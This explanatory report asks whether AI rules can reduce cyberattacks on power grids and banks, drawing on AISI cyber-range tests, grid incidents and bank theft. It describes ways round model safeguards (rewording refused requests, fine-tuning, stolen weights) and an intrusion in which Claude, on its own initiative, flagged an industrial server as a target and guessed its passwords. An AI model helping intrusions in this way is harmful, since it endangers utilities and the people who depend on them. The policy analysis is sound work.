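# Whether AI regulation can reduce cyber risk to power grids and banks

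## What is the question, and what would have to be true for AI rules to help?

AI regulation is the set of laws, licences and formal commitments that govern who may build, test, sell and use artificial intelligence. Part of it concerns cyberattacks. The most capable AI models can now find software flaws and carry out long intrusions in test networks. Governments have begun to write rules for the companies that build these models, partly in the hope of protecting essential systems such as power grids and banks.

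AI companies train models and sell access to them. An intruder, perhaps in another country, could use one of these models to break into a power company or a bank and cut off electricity to homes or stop payments. An AI rule binds the AI company, which did not carry out the attack and may never have dealt with the victim. The intruder is already breaking criminal law and will not obey an AI rule either. So whether the rule makes these outages less likely depends on what the intruder can still do once the AI company has complied.

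Governments still have a practical reason to regulate AI companies. They can find these companies, while the people who attack grids often live beyond the reach of any court. Few companies build frontier models, and those that sell access to them can monitor what their customers do.

Power companies and banks also face a separate risk from the AI systems they install themselves. *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI* (Crichton, Ji and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes failures of these systems from the malicious use of AI against infrastructure. Such failures can be serious. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which a grid operator's AI assistant draws on a tampered source and recommends a plausible but unsafe switching action. But the debate over frontier models and cyberattacks is mostly about malicious use.

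### The parts of an attack

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A model loses that label as better ones appear, but it keeps its abilities. Many developers run their frontier models on computers they control and sell access over the internet, which lets them add safeguards such as refusals, filters, monitoring and account bans. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, called weights, are available for anyone to download and run. Its developer cannot see how people use the downloaded copies or withdraw them.

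A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that an attacker can use. An exploit is the code or procedure that turns the flaw into access or damage. A patch is a change that removes the flaw, but each user has to install it. Until a company does, it is as exposed as before, possibly more, because attackers can study a published patch to find the flaw. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the scientific evidence on general-purpose AI, state-linked groups already use AI to analyse vulnerabilities that others have disclosed. Many intrusions need no software flaw because a stolen password is enough.

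How quickly a patch is installed depends on the kind of computer. Information technology (IT) handles information such as email, accounts and customer records. Operational technology (OT) runs physical equipment such as breakers, turbines and pumps. NIST, the US government's standards institute, describes OT as programmable systems that interact with the physical environment or manage devices that do. Banks depend mainly on IT, while power companies depend on both.

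NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) explains why office computing practices often work poorly for control systems. Office computers can usually be rebooted without much trouble, but restarting a control system often disturbs the process it runs. Its owner therefore plans outages days or weeks ahead, and both vendor and owner test updates thoroughly before installation. The equipment commonly stays in service for 10 to 15 years, compared with three to five for IT, and some of it runs operating systems whose vendors no longer issue patches. Older controllers may lack the capacity for encryption or error logs. OT is also much less isolated than it used to be, because standard networking gear has replaced proprietary equipment and companies have connected their control systems to their business networks. An intruder who gets into the email system may therefore be able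 to reach the systems that control circuit breakers.

Critical infrastructure means systems whose failure would seriously harm a society. Official lists can be much broader. Mercatus Center's *Critical Risks*, a critique of US policy, reports that the US list includes casinos, cosmetics makers and shopping centres. Power grids and payment systems would belong on even the narrowest list.

### Who attacks, and why

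The annual threat assessment from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI, 2026), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, names China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and ransomware groups as the critical threats to American networks and infrastructure. Presenting the assessment to the Senate, Director of National Intelligence Gabbard said they seek intelligence, options for future disruption, and money (Gabbard, 2026, *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI*).

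States combine these differently. According to ODNI, China and Russia work on "pre-positioning", which means gaining access to a network now so they can disrupt it later, for instance in a war. Iran's successes have been against poorly defended targets. North Korea steals to pay for its weapons programmes. It also places IT workers with false credentials inside foreign companies, and no safeguard on an AI model would prevent them from gaining access that way.

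Criminal groups want money. Their best-known tool is ransomware, which locks a victim's data or systems until the victim pays. ODNI reports that ransomware groups are shifting to faster, more frequent attacks. Hacktivists act for a cause and often want publicity. Terrorist groups are also a possible threat. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) suggests that future AI could help small groups attack infrastructure, and that they may be more willing than states to do so because they have less to fear from retaliation.

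A criminal who finds one bank too hard to attack can try another, but a state that wants a foothold in a particular grid will keep trying, using its own specialists and tools. A rule might therefore discourage a good deal of crime but have little effect on the attack that governments fear most, or it might keep a small group from attempting something that only states could do before.

### Risk as likelihood times loss

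Cyber risk is the likelihood of a successful attack multiplied by the loss the attack causes. NIST defines *risk* more loosely, as typically a function of likelihood and adverse impact. Multiplication is the simplest such function, and the product is the expected average loss over some period.

A rule can reduce either likelihood or loss. If a provider bans a criminal group's accounts and the group gives up, likelihood falls. A duty to keep tested backups reduces the loss by shortening the outage, though it may not keep any intruders out. Separating a power company's office network from its control network reduces both, because fewer intruders reach the breakers and those who get through reach fewer of them. The two factors can also move in opposite directions. Suppose a rule pushes every bank towards the same security product. Each bank may become harder to break into, but a flaw in the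 product would affect all of them at once. Such a product is a shared dependency, meaning a supplier or piece of software that many institutions rely on.

The formula treats a stream of small frauds and a single vast blackout as equal whenever their averages match, and few governments would agree. It is also hard to apply, because very large attacks are too rare for past records to be much help in estimating their likelihood, and because attackers react to defenses. Unlike a storm, an intruder studies a grid before striking, and a rule that protects large banks may simply send criminals to small ones.

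Bernardi and colleagues extend the same idea into a sequence of events. Someone develops an AI capability, it spreads to users, one of them puts it to harmful use, that use causes an initial harm such as a grid going down, and wider damage follows. Governments can step in before any of these events. The earliest measures change which capabilities exist and who gets them. The paper calls all later measures adaptation, which includes deterring attackers, blocking their attempts and limiting the damage. Its examples for infrastructure include international agreements on prosecuting attackers, backup power for hospitals and drills for restarting a grid.

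Two bodies of law roughly match the two ends of that sequence. Developer rules are legal duties or commitments that bind companies that build AI models. Operator rules are security and resilience duties that bind power companies, banks and their suppliers.

### What a developer rule has to achieve

A rule might require developers to keep their models from helping with attacks. This restriction would prevent a particular blackout only if the attacker needed AI, used a model the rule covers, was stopped by a refusal or a ban, and could find no other way to carry out the attack.

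Attackers need AI to different degrees. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) separates "uplift", where a model helps a person do what would otherwise take more skill, from "autonomy", where the model itself runs the attack from reconnaissance to the final objective. Uplift helps an expert team less than it helps a novice, but even experts might want autonomy because it lets them try more targets at once. Crichton and colleagues caution that AI alone is not necessarily a new threat, because capable and motivated attackers already target infrastructure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judges that some malicious actors would be unlikely to attack without AI, but as of February 2026 it could not tell whether AI had raised the overall scale and severity of attacks. Better detection could explain part of the recorded rise. A later analysis, *Sovereign by necessity?*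 (2026), holds that the marginal cost of a sophisticated intrusion attempt is falling fast. If so, the group of attackers who could not or would not attack without AI is growing.

A law applies only to companies within its jurisdiction, and it usually has to specify how large or capable a model must be before duties apply. Bernardi and colleagues observe that the cost of training a model to a given level of capability keeps falling. A threshold fixed at one level would therefore cover smaller and smaller developers, eventually perhaps individuals, which they consider impractical and undesirable. A threshold that rises as the most advanced models improve avoids this problem, but dangerous older models can then fall below it.

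The safeguard also has to work. Users can get round refusals with clever prompts, and thieves can steal a model's weights. Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on new data, can also remove safeguards. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that this affects closed models too when the developer sells fine-tuning as a service, so banning open weights would solve only part of the problem.

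The last issue is substitution, the attacker's switch to another model, tool or method. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) argues that restricting particular models delays particular exploits against particular products, but helps less at the level where the policy debate takes place. The best objection, which the paper also sets out, is that much of an AI attacker's success comes from the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and checks its work. Building a good scaffold takes months of expert effort, so the typical attacker may have nothing left without the frontier model. The paper replies that states and organised criminals, whom the policy is meant to stop, can build scaffolds, and that everyone else can copy one after it is published.

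That answer is persuasive about states but weaker about everyone else, because "after publication" may be months away, and a delay is worth something if defenders use it. Still, all four conditions have to hold for the same attacker at the same time, so the least satisfied condition limits how much the rule can help. The right comparison is with what the attacker could have done anyway. Specialists use the term "marginal risk" for the amount by which releasing a model raises risk beyond what existing models and other technology already pose.

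### Better tools for defenders, harder targets

Developer rules can also help without anyone having to stop an attacker. A model that can find a vulnerability for an intruder can also find it for the software's maker. If a rule or commitment gives defenders the strongest models first, they can look for flaws before attackers have equally good tools. Bernardi and colleagues think this is promising because widely available systems may lag behind the most advanced ones.

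This route works only if the defender gets access, finds the flaws that matter and passes them to someone who can write a patch, and the power company or bank then installs it before an attacker arrives. For OT, installing the patch can take longest. Defenders also adopt AI tools more slowly than attackers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that defenders in critical sectors hesitate to use tools that lack standard quality checks, a constraint attackers do not share. It adds that overly strict safeguards can hamper defenders, whose requests may look just like an attacker's. A badly written rule for AI developers could therefore obstruct some attackers but hinder defenders more.

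Rules for operators don't depend on any of this. A well-separated control network resists an intruder whether they used a frontier model, an open-weight model or no AI, and a practised recovery plan works after any of these attacks. For the same reason, the Mercatus Center asks whether special security treatment for AI makes sense alongside rules that apply to every technology. Operator rules are hard to carry out, though. There are thousands of operators, and Crichton and colleagues found large gaps in money and staff within and between sectors. A duty that a large bank meets easily may be beyond a small utility, and a company can satisfy an inspector without becoming much harder to attack.

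### The rules on offer and the two answers

Developer rules fall into five families.

- Testing and reporting duties make a developer look for dangerous abilities before release and disclose what it finds.
- Safeguard duties require it to refuse, filter and monitor harmful requests and to ban abusive users.
- Access limits reserve a model's strongest cyber abilities for vetted users, an arrangement known as trusted access.
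- Export controls and limits on open weights try to keep powerful models away from people a government does not trust.
- Internal security duties aim to prevent the theft of models and to contain those still under test.

Operator rules fall into two groups. Security rules for power companies cover, for example, who can access control systems and how the company responds to an intrusion. Resilience rules require banks to keep essential services running through an attack or restore them quickly, and to manage their dependence on suppliers.

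People who expect rules for AI developers to help argue that the rules need not stop every attacker. They say most attackers are not elite state teams, and many give up or choose easier work when an attack takes more time or money. Because a few developers hold the best tools, a few duties on those developers can affect many users. Even a short lead over attackers gives defenders time to find and fix the worst vulnerabilities.

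Sceptics reply that the groups most able to black out a region depend least on commercial AI services, and that other attackers will switch to open-weight or foreign models or go back to using stolen passwords. They also argue that refusals and vetting slow down legitimate defenders, and that governments count passing a law as a success while old equipment stays unpatched. They think the effort should focus on the operators instead.

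Many people on both sides support operator rules. They disagree about how much developer rules add, which depends on how long an attacker needs to find a substitute for a restricted AI model and how much of that time power companies and banks use to strengthen their defenses.

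## What can frontier AI models do in a cyberattack today?

Restricting frontier models can protect a grid or a bank only if those models make attacks easier or more effective. Some of the most detailed public measurements of their hacking ability come from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models before and after release. In one kind of test, AISI gives a model many separate hacking problems, graded by how long a human expert would need to solve them. In the other, it puts the model in a cyber range, a simulated network, and records how far the model gets towards a goal. Both tests measure what a model can do on its own, not how much it would help a human attacker.

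### Measuring ability by the length of the task

AISI expresses the results of its first kind of test as a time horizon, the length of task, in expert working time, that a model completes at a given success rate. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives the example of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. The 16 minutes indicate the difficulty of the tasks, and the model itself may need more or less time.

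In each task, the model must find and exploit a weakness in a self-contained target. AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It then uses a model's successes and failures across all the tasks to estimate the task length, in expert time, at which the model would succeed 80% of the time. Every model gets a simple scaffold and at most 2.5 million tokens per task (tokens are the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes). This limit makes the models comparable, but the results understate what they could do with more tokens.

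AISI then fits an exponential curve to the results of the best models over time. In November 2025 it estimated that the time horizon was doubling every 8 months, or growing about 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026 its estimate of the doubling time had fallen to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024, which implies nearly sixfold growth a year. Leaving out any one model keeps the February estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The estimate is also close to the 4.2 months that AISI calculates for general software tasks using data from METR, a research non-profit.

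Two later models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, far exceeded both trends and did too well for the test to measure them properly. AISI's longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same with five of them, and with the sixth once AISI lifted the token limit. When a model solves nearly every task, the test can't distinguish a time horizon of 12 hours from one several times longer. The estimates are therefore good evidence that ability grew very fast up to early 2026, but a poor guide to current ability.

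The tasks are also separate puzzles, whereas an intruder in a company network has to carry out many such steps in sequence, choose what to try next and recover from mistakes. AISI built its ranges to test whether models can do this.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

"The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a small corporate network. A human expert would need about twenty hours to complete it, according to *Sovereign by necessity?*. "Cooling Tower" simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, so it is closer to a power company's OT. In both ranges, the attacker starts with access to the network, AISI has built in a route to the goal, and nobody is defending the network.

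AISI reported in April 2026 that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that this version succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI later received a newer version of the model, which solved The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It also solved Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 solved The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts.

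With only ten attempts, a rise from three successes to six could be luck. But even one success on Cooling Tower shows that a model can complete it unaided. AISI also points out that big jumps in ability do not always require a new model release, because a later version of an existing model can be noticeably stronger. A law that requires a single test before release could miss such an improvement.

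A 30% success rate is more useful to an attacker when the network is unmonitored. On an undefended network, a failed attempt wastes only computing time, so the attacker can try again. If attempts are independent, three give a 66% chance of at least one success, and ten give 97%. On a monitored network, the first failure may set off an alarm that prevents a second attempt.

### Zero Energy

AISI's hardest range so far, "Zero Energy", simulates the IT network of a fictional firm that does sensitive commercial research, not a power company as its name suggests. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), it has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted route through the network. The aim, according to the accompanying technical report, AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), is to find out whether models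 can discover and exploit a path through such a network by themselves.

The security company SpecterOps helped build the range, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's cyber security agency, helped review its design. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists some of the range's protections, including single sign-on, a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and protective software on individual computers. Corporate, management and research systems sit in three separate parts of the network. Each model began with a connection to the network but no login credentials. AISI told each model to gain administrative control of the research part and gave it no further guidance.

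AISI tested three OpenAI models.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

A twelfth GPT-6 Astra run ended early because of an unrelated infrastructure fault. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The medians are a better guide to what an attacker could expect than this run, which most headlines cite. AISI notes that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

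GPT-6.2 Astra could still fail sometimes despite twelve successes in a row, since a model with a true success rate of 80% would have about a 7% chance of such a streak. Still, the streak suggests much greater reliability than three in ten, and on a harder network. AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the range and expected it to last much longer. Some press coverage compared those five months with the model's five hours. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) objects that this compares building a test with passing it, not human attackers with AI attackers.

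AISI also reported that the two Astra models formed hypotheses about the systems they faced, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, none of which it had seen in its earlier ranges. AISI considers that its results support OpenAI's "Critical" rating for cybersecurity, the highest level in OpenAI's safety framework. A model can reach that level in either of two ways, one of which is to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

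The prices matter mostly to attackers who want to hit many targets. At the median cost, a thousand attempts on networks like Zero Energy would total $168,000, which a successful ransomware group could afford. A state that wants access to one particular grid gains more from freeing its few best specialists for other work, since money was never its main obstacle.

### What the ranges leave out

AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for these tests, so attackers may get much less help from the versions sold to the public. When OpenAI tested attempts to get around the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden cyber help, and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. These rates don't measure the chance of stopping an intrusion, because a long attack takes many requests and a user can reword one that fails. For a bank or a power company, Zero Energy represents an attacker who has defeated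 the safeguards, stolen the model or found an equally capable one without them. It also gives governments an idea of the capabilities that the safeguards restrict.

The absence of defenders is a bigger gap. Zero Energy had automated protection on its computers, but no security team, human or AI, to notice an intruder and respond, so the results don't show whether a model could avoid detection, keep its access or do damage in a live network. Large banks usually have people watching their networks day and night, who would have time to cut off an intrusion that takes 15 hours. The undefended range is more realistic for a small utility with nobody on duty overnight, which might not notice an intrusion until morning, when a typical run would be nearly over.

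Other evidence suggests that models are better at breaking in than at hiding. In March 2026 the NCSC described their attacks as noisy and fairly easy to detect. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a June study that included defensive software on the target machines, found that models could adapt to get past some of it but left warning signals, and that their results varied a lot from run to run. Both findings predate the Astra models. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* later compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on short individual challenges. Astra scored 100% against Sol's 94% in simulated network attacks and 100% against 85% in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, but its evasion score was almost the same, at 52% against 51%. If that pattern holds in real networks, an operator with good monitoring still has an advantage over an AI intruder, provided someone responds to the alerts.

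AISI also misconfigured Zero Energy, which let the models reach internal systems that they should have reached only after breaking in from outside. The models still had no passwords, but AISI treats them as having started from "assumed compromise", as if an attacker already had a foothold. The test is therefore weak evidence about whether models can break in from the internet and better evidence about what they can do once inside. That later stage matters a great deal for infrastructure, because attackers often gain a foothold with stolen passwords and some states may already have one. The result should worry a power company that relies on strong perimeter defenses and leaves its internal network open. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version of the range.

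How secure AISI's simulated network was is debatable. "Hardened" covers a range of conditions, which may explain why AISI's results seem to contradict Irregular's finding that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. Zorz reports that AISI had to turn off some Windows protections that did not work well in its simulation, including one that guards stored login secrets. The computers' updates also dated from before September 2026. A bank that installs updates promptly and keeps those protections on would be harder to attack than this network, while the old, unpatched control systems in many power companies would be easier.

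Zero Energy, the simulated company, was also simpler than a real one. Its network was small and had no cloud services, real users or forgotten old systems. An attacker therefore had less to search but also fewer ways in, since there were no employees to trick or neglected servers to find. It is hard to tell which effect is larger. Because it had no cloud services, Zero Energy least resembles a bank that depends heavily on cloud suppliers.

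In the Zero Energy runs, the models gained control over computers in a research department but never caused anything like a blackout or a halt in payments. An attacker who wants to cut off electricity has to get from the office network to the control network and then know what to do there. Of these three ranges, only Cooling Tower has an industrial control system, and the model that solved it did so in 3 of 10 attempts with nobody trying to stop it. There is therefore much less evidence that models can disrupt physical equipment than that they can break into office networks.

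Some omissions, though, may make the results understate what attackers could do with these models. AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", because a better scaffold or a larger budget could improve them. A human could also improve them by steering the model when it gets stuck, as many real attackers would. AISI did not measure how much that would help.

### How the National Cyber Security Centre reads the results

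On the day AISI published, the NCSC responded with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which argues that the progress of frontier models changes the risk calculation for every organisation. The agency thinks it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise a proportion of UK company networks, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), which quotes the post at length. The networks most at risk are those that fall short of Cyber Essentials, a certificate of basic security, or the Cyber Assessment Framework, a more demanding standard that UK regulators use for essential services. The NCSC does not conclude that AI can now reliably break into any well-secured company.

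The NCSC expects that defenders could detect most such attacks. It also expects open-weight models to reach a comparable level during 2027, and it considers any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier probably out of date. A power company that decided two years ago to accept the risk of an old, exposed server should therefore reconsider.

The NCSC gives familiar advice to remove systems from the internet if they do not need to be there, strengthen logins, keep tested backups and practise responding to an attack. More unusually, it wants organisations to patch internet-facing systems within hours rather than days. A bank may manage that for much of its office IT, but a power company usually cannot do it for its control systems. For those systems, the more useful advice is to disconnect whatever nobody can patch or monitor, or at least put it behind other protections.

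Attacks outside the laboratory look less inventive so far. A week before the Zero Energy results, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were working faster, more cheaply and on a larger scale, often with open-weight models or access bought from illegal resellers. But they exploited only known weaknesses, and the tools gave them no ability that a typical attacker lacked before.

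At least two explanations could account for the gap between these attacks and the original research that AISI saw in its range. Safeguards and access limits may be keeping attackers from using the strongest models, in which case rules for developers are giving defenders more time. Or attackers may not need the strongest models while so many known weaknesses remain open. If so, restricting those models will change little until companies fix the weaknesses that cheaper tools can already exploit.

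## How do attacks on power grids and banks cause harm, and which steps can AI take over?

AISI's cyber ranges mostly measure how well a model can take over computers. To cause a blackout, an attacker also has to reach the equipment that controls the power supply and do something there that staff cannot quickly undo. At a bank, the equivalent targets are payment systems and account records. The danger that frontier models add depends on which of these steps they make easier.

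### From the office network to the breakers

Documented grid attacks mostly follow the same order. The attacker enters the office network, often with a stolen password, then explores it, collects more passwords and looks for a connection to the control network. Once inside the control network, the attacker studies the equipment, sometimes for months, and then sends commands that have a physical effect. The simplest command opens a circuit breaker, a switch that disconnects part of the grid. Some attackers also wreck computers or jam phone lines to slow repairs.

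Criminals often have no reason to go beyond the office network, because they can extort money from there. In October 2026 an intrusion disrupted billing and telephones at a Colorado electricity cooperative (Topping, 2026, *Network intrusion disrupts Sangre de Cristo Electric Association services in Colorado*). A ransomware group claimed to have stolen data and threatened more disruption.

The best-known cyberattack to cause a blackout hit three power companies in western Ukraine on 23 December 2015 and cut off about 225,000 customers. ICS-CERT's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (2016), a US government alert, reports that the attackers operated breakers remotely with legitimate credentials. They used the same controls as the companies' own staff. They opened breakers at 30 substations, according to Dragos' *10 Years Since the First Ukraine Power Grid Attack*.

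The attackers also tried to prolong the blackout. OT Security Notes (2026), a set of lecture notes, lists fake calls that swamped the companies' call centres, software that wiped workstations, and sabotage of backup power supplies. Power still returned within one to six hours, because staff drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand. The companies needed months to restore their IT.

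The Center for Infrastructure Protection & Homeland Security (2016) judged the overall impact relatively low, because Ukraine had more than 40 million people and the outage lasted less than ten hours. Comparing the number of customers who lost power with the population understates the outage's reach a little, since one customer is often a whole household, but the outage still affected only a small share of the country.

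In December 2016 attackers struck again, at a transmission substation near Kyiv, and cut the city's electricity consumption by roughly a fifth for about an hour, until staff switched to manual control and restored power. *ICS Defense Use Case No. 6* (E-ISAC and SANS, 2017) analyses the malware linked to this attack, which could send commands to breakers by itself. Attackers had automated the last step of a grid attack years before language models could write useful code, but they still had to fit the malware to the equipment at that substation.

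### Poland and Britain

On 29 December 2025, in freezing weather, attackers hit at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms. They disabled the controllers that connect each farm to the grid operator, according to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, Poland's national computer emergency team. The operator could no longer monitor or control the farms remotely, but the farms kept generating electricity. CERT Polska also reports that losing all 30 would not have destabilised Poland's power system at the time.

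These attackers needed little ingenuity to get in, because the farms' remote-access devices did not require a second login factor and many controllers still had their default passwords. On the same day, the attackers tried to wipe computers at a plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers, but security software blocked the attempt. They had spent months inside the plant's network and had shown particular interest in its industrial systems.

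The attackers got further at a smaller plant, which supplies heat to 50,000 residents. According to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026), they entered through a badly configured private mobile network and stopped a steam turbine and the plant's water treatment. The operators reacted quickly and nobody lost heating. CERT Polska blames a group linked to Russia's Federal Security Service, while the security companies ESET and Dragos point to a different group with moderate confidence (The Hacker News, 2026).

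The most recent confirmed case of lost generation was in Britain, where a cyberattack in July 2026 took a small generator offline, reportedly for four days (Zorz, *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days*, 2026). The energy minister, Michael Shanks, confirmed the incident but called the generator "tiny" and said nobody lost power (Envirotec, *Iran-linked cyber attack reportedly shuts UK energy generator for four days*, 2026). Press reports attribute the attack to hackers linked to Iran, but the government has not publicly done so or explained how the attackers got in.

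A group called CyberAv3ngers has begun a new campaign against the US energy sector, according to the security company Palo Alto Networks, cited by Geller (2026) in *U.S. energy utilities in crosshairs of Iran-linked hackers*. In early December 2026, pro-Russian hackers defaced the Kyiv electricity distributor's website, which residents were using to cope with long outages. Russian strikes on energy infrastructure had caused those outages, as Antoniuk (2026) explains in *Russian hackers target Kyiv electric utility website amid widespread power outages*. AI rules would not prevent blackouts caused by such strikes.

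### Why one plant's secrets matter

These attacks caused short or small losses partly because doing lasting damage takes more knowledge than disconnecting equipment. An intruder with access to the control screen can open a breaker, but to destroy a machine they must know how it fails, which protections would shut it down first, and how that plant has set them. Two plants may use the same model of controller for different jobs, so a command that floods a tank in one may switch on a fan in the other.

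Cyberattacks can physically destroy equipment, as Idaho National Laboratory showed in 2007 when it destroyed a diesel generator in a simulated attack. More recently, an intruder opened refrigeration valves at an Israeli food producer, flooding the compressors with liquid carbon dioxide and ruining them. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* argues that sending the command was easy, but that few attackers have the refrigeration engineering knowledge to cause this damage. It contrasts the attack with ZionSiphon, malware aimed at Israeli water plants, which deleted itself before doing anything.

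ZionSiphon is weaker evidence for that argument than it looks. A current AI model could probably find the programming error that triggered the deletion. But ZionSiphon's makers had also left out working code to change chlorine levels and water pressure, so fixing the error would not have been enough to make the attack work.

AI models learn general engineering from textbooks, but they lack the wiring, settings and operating routines of a particular plant. An intruder can steal some of this information. At the large Polish plant, the attackers took screenshots and copied sensitive information about its operations. A model could sort through such material much faster than a person, but it would have trouble telling whether an old diagram still matched the equipment. Testing a command on the live plant would settle the question but might alert the operators.

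Manual operation limits how long a successful attack lasts. Attackers can open a breaker from another country, but a technician at the substation can still close it by hand. This worked in Ukraine because the grid's design allowed it and enough people knew how to do it. It would work less well if an attack hit more unstaffed sites than the available crews could visit. Crews also cannot switch a ruined transformer back on. In two of the Polish cases, the attackers also disabled protection relays, the devices that detect and isolate faults, which makes restoring power riskier.

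### What AI has done in industrial systems

*AI in the Breach*, by the OT security company Dragos, is the most detailed public account of AI use in an intrusion that came close to industrial equipment. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker broke into nine Mexican government bodies, using Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models for much of the technical work. Gambit Security uncovered the campaign and asked Dragos to examine the January intrusion at Monterrey's water and drainage utility. Dragos based its report on more than 350 recovered files, most of them malicious scripts that the AI had written.

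Claude planned the intrusion and wrote the tools, while GPT processed the stolen data and produced reports in Spanish. Claude's main program had 17,000 lines and 49 modules, all built on publicly known techniques. When something failed, Claude revised the code. In two days, it turned a basic tool for controlling compromised machines into a professional one. Dragos estimates that the AI did in hours what would normally take days or weeks.

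SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion* describes an attacker who was looking for data and had not asked about industrial systems. While mapping the utility's office network, Claude found a server that connected to those systems, identified its function and recommended it as a priority target. Claude then compiled likely passwords from the vendor's documents and from information about the utility, and ran two automated rounds of guesses, all of which failed. The attacker went back to stealing data, and the security firm Dragos found no evidence that anyone had reached the control systems.

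An ordinary good password was enough to stop the attack. The same attack might have succeeded at the Polish wind farms, which had left default passwords in place.

Dragos concludes that current models bring no new abilities specific to operational technology (OT), and it has not seen attackers use autonomous AI to disrupt infrastructure. But it thinks AI makes control systems more visible to intruders already in the office network and gives defenders less time to react. It therefore advises operators to monitor their control networks as well as trying to keep intruders out. Dragos sells such monitoring, but the advice is reasonable, since a utility with a weaker password would have needed another way to notice the intruder.

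Help Net Security overstates Claude's role when it argues that the model supplied "exactly the ingredient" whose absence has kept such attacks rare. Claude could tell that the server was important, but the intrusion ended before it had to show any knowledge of pumps or water treatment. The target was also a water utility rather than a power company, and the models involved are now several generations old.

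Forescout, another security company, tested a step much closer to the machinery in 2026. It had a working exploit for one programmable logic controller (PLC), a small, rugged computer that runs equipment such as valves and motors. The company wanted Claude to adapt the exploit to a similar model from the same manufacturer. Claude had the old exploit, a copy of the second controller's software and a real device to practise on.

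Claude succeeded, but only with a lot of expert help. The researchers steered it away from dead ends, supplied missing technical context, showed it where the flaw was and switched to a stronger version partway through. The final stage took 8 hours and 32 minutes, spread over several days, and cost $535.74. Once the main obstacle was gone, Claude produced two working variants in 12 minutes. But when the researchers asked for a program that would give them lasting control of the device, one attempt overwrote permanent memory and destroyed the controller.

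Forescout concedes that the same researcher might have adapted the exploit faster and more cheaply without AI, and without destroying the controller. But the experiment used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, and a later model has since completed AISI's simulated industrial attack without help, though in only 3 of 10 attempts. The same work might therefore take less help from an expert today. Destroying the controller is a failure for an attacker who wants lasting control, but it may be enough for one who wants an outage. In Poland, the attackers disabled controllers on purpose.

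Attackers may not need an exploit this difficult. Many controllers are reachable from the internet and accept commands from anyone with the right software. In August 2026, five US agencies warned that attackers were using AI to write scripts for Siemens controllers, with energy among the most targeted sectors (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA, *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs*, 2026). The scripts combine public software with published information about known flaws. The agencies believe AI has dramatically reduced the expertise and time such tools require.

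The agencies also judge that the attackers are probably still exploring and preparing, and the advisory describes no resulting damage. The advisory is good evidence that AI helps people reach exposed controllers, but not that it helps them work out what to do next. One of the agencies' main recommendations is to take the controllers off the internet, which would stop these scripts whether a person or an AI wrote them.

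### Theft, outage and loss of confidence

A bank's deposits and payments are records on computers, so an attacker doesn't have to learn to control machinery. The skills that models showed in AISI's office networks therefore take an attacker closer to the goal at a bank than at a power company. But banks protect their payment systems with further checks, and an attacker still has to learn how a particular bank uses them.

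Theft is the simplest kind of harm. In February 2016, thieves who had hacked Bangladesh's central bank used SWIFT, the network banks use to send each other payment instructions, to order transfers of nearly $1 billion from its account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. Most of the transfers failed, but $81 million reached accounts in the Philippines, and much of it was laundered through casinos. US prosecutors later charged a North Korean programmer in connection with the theft.

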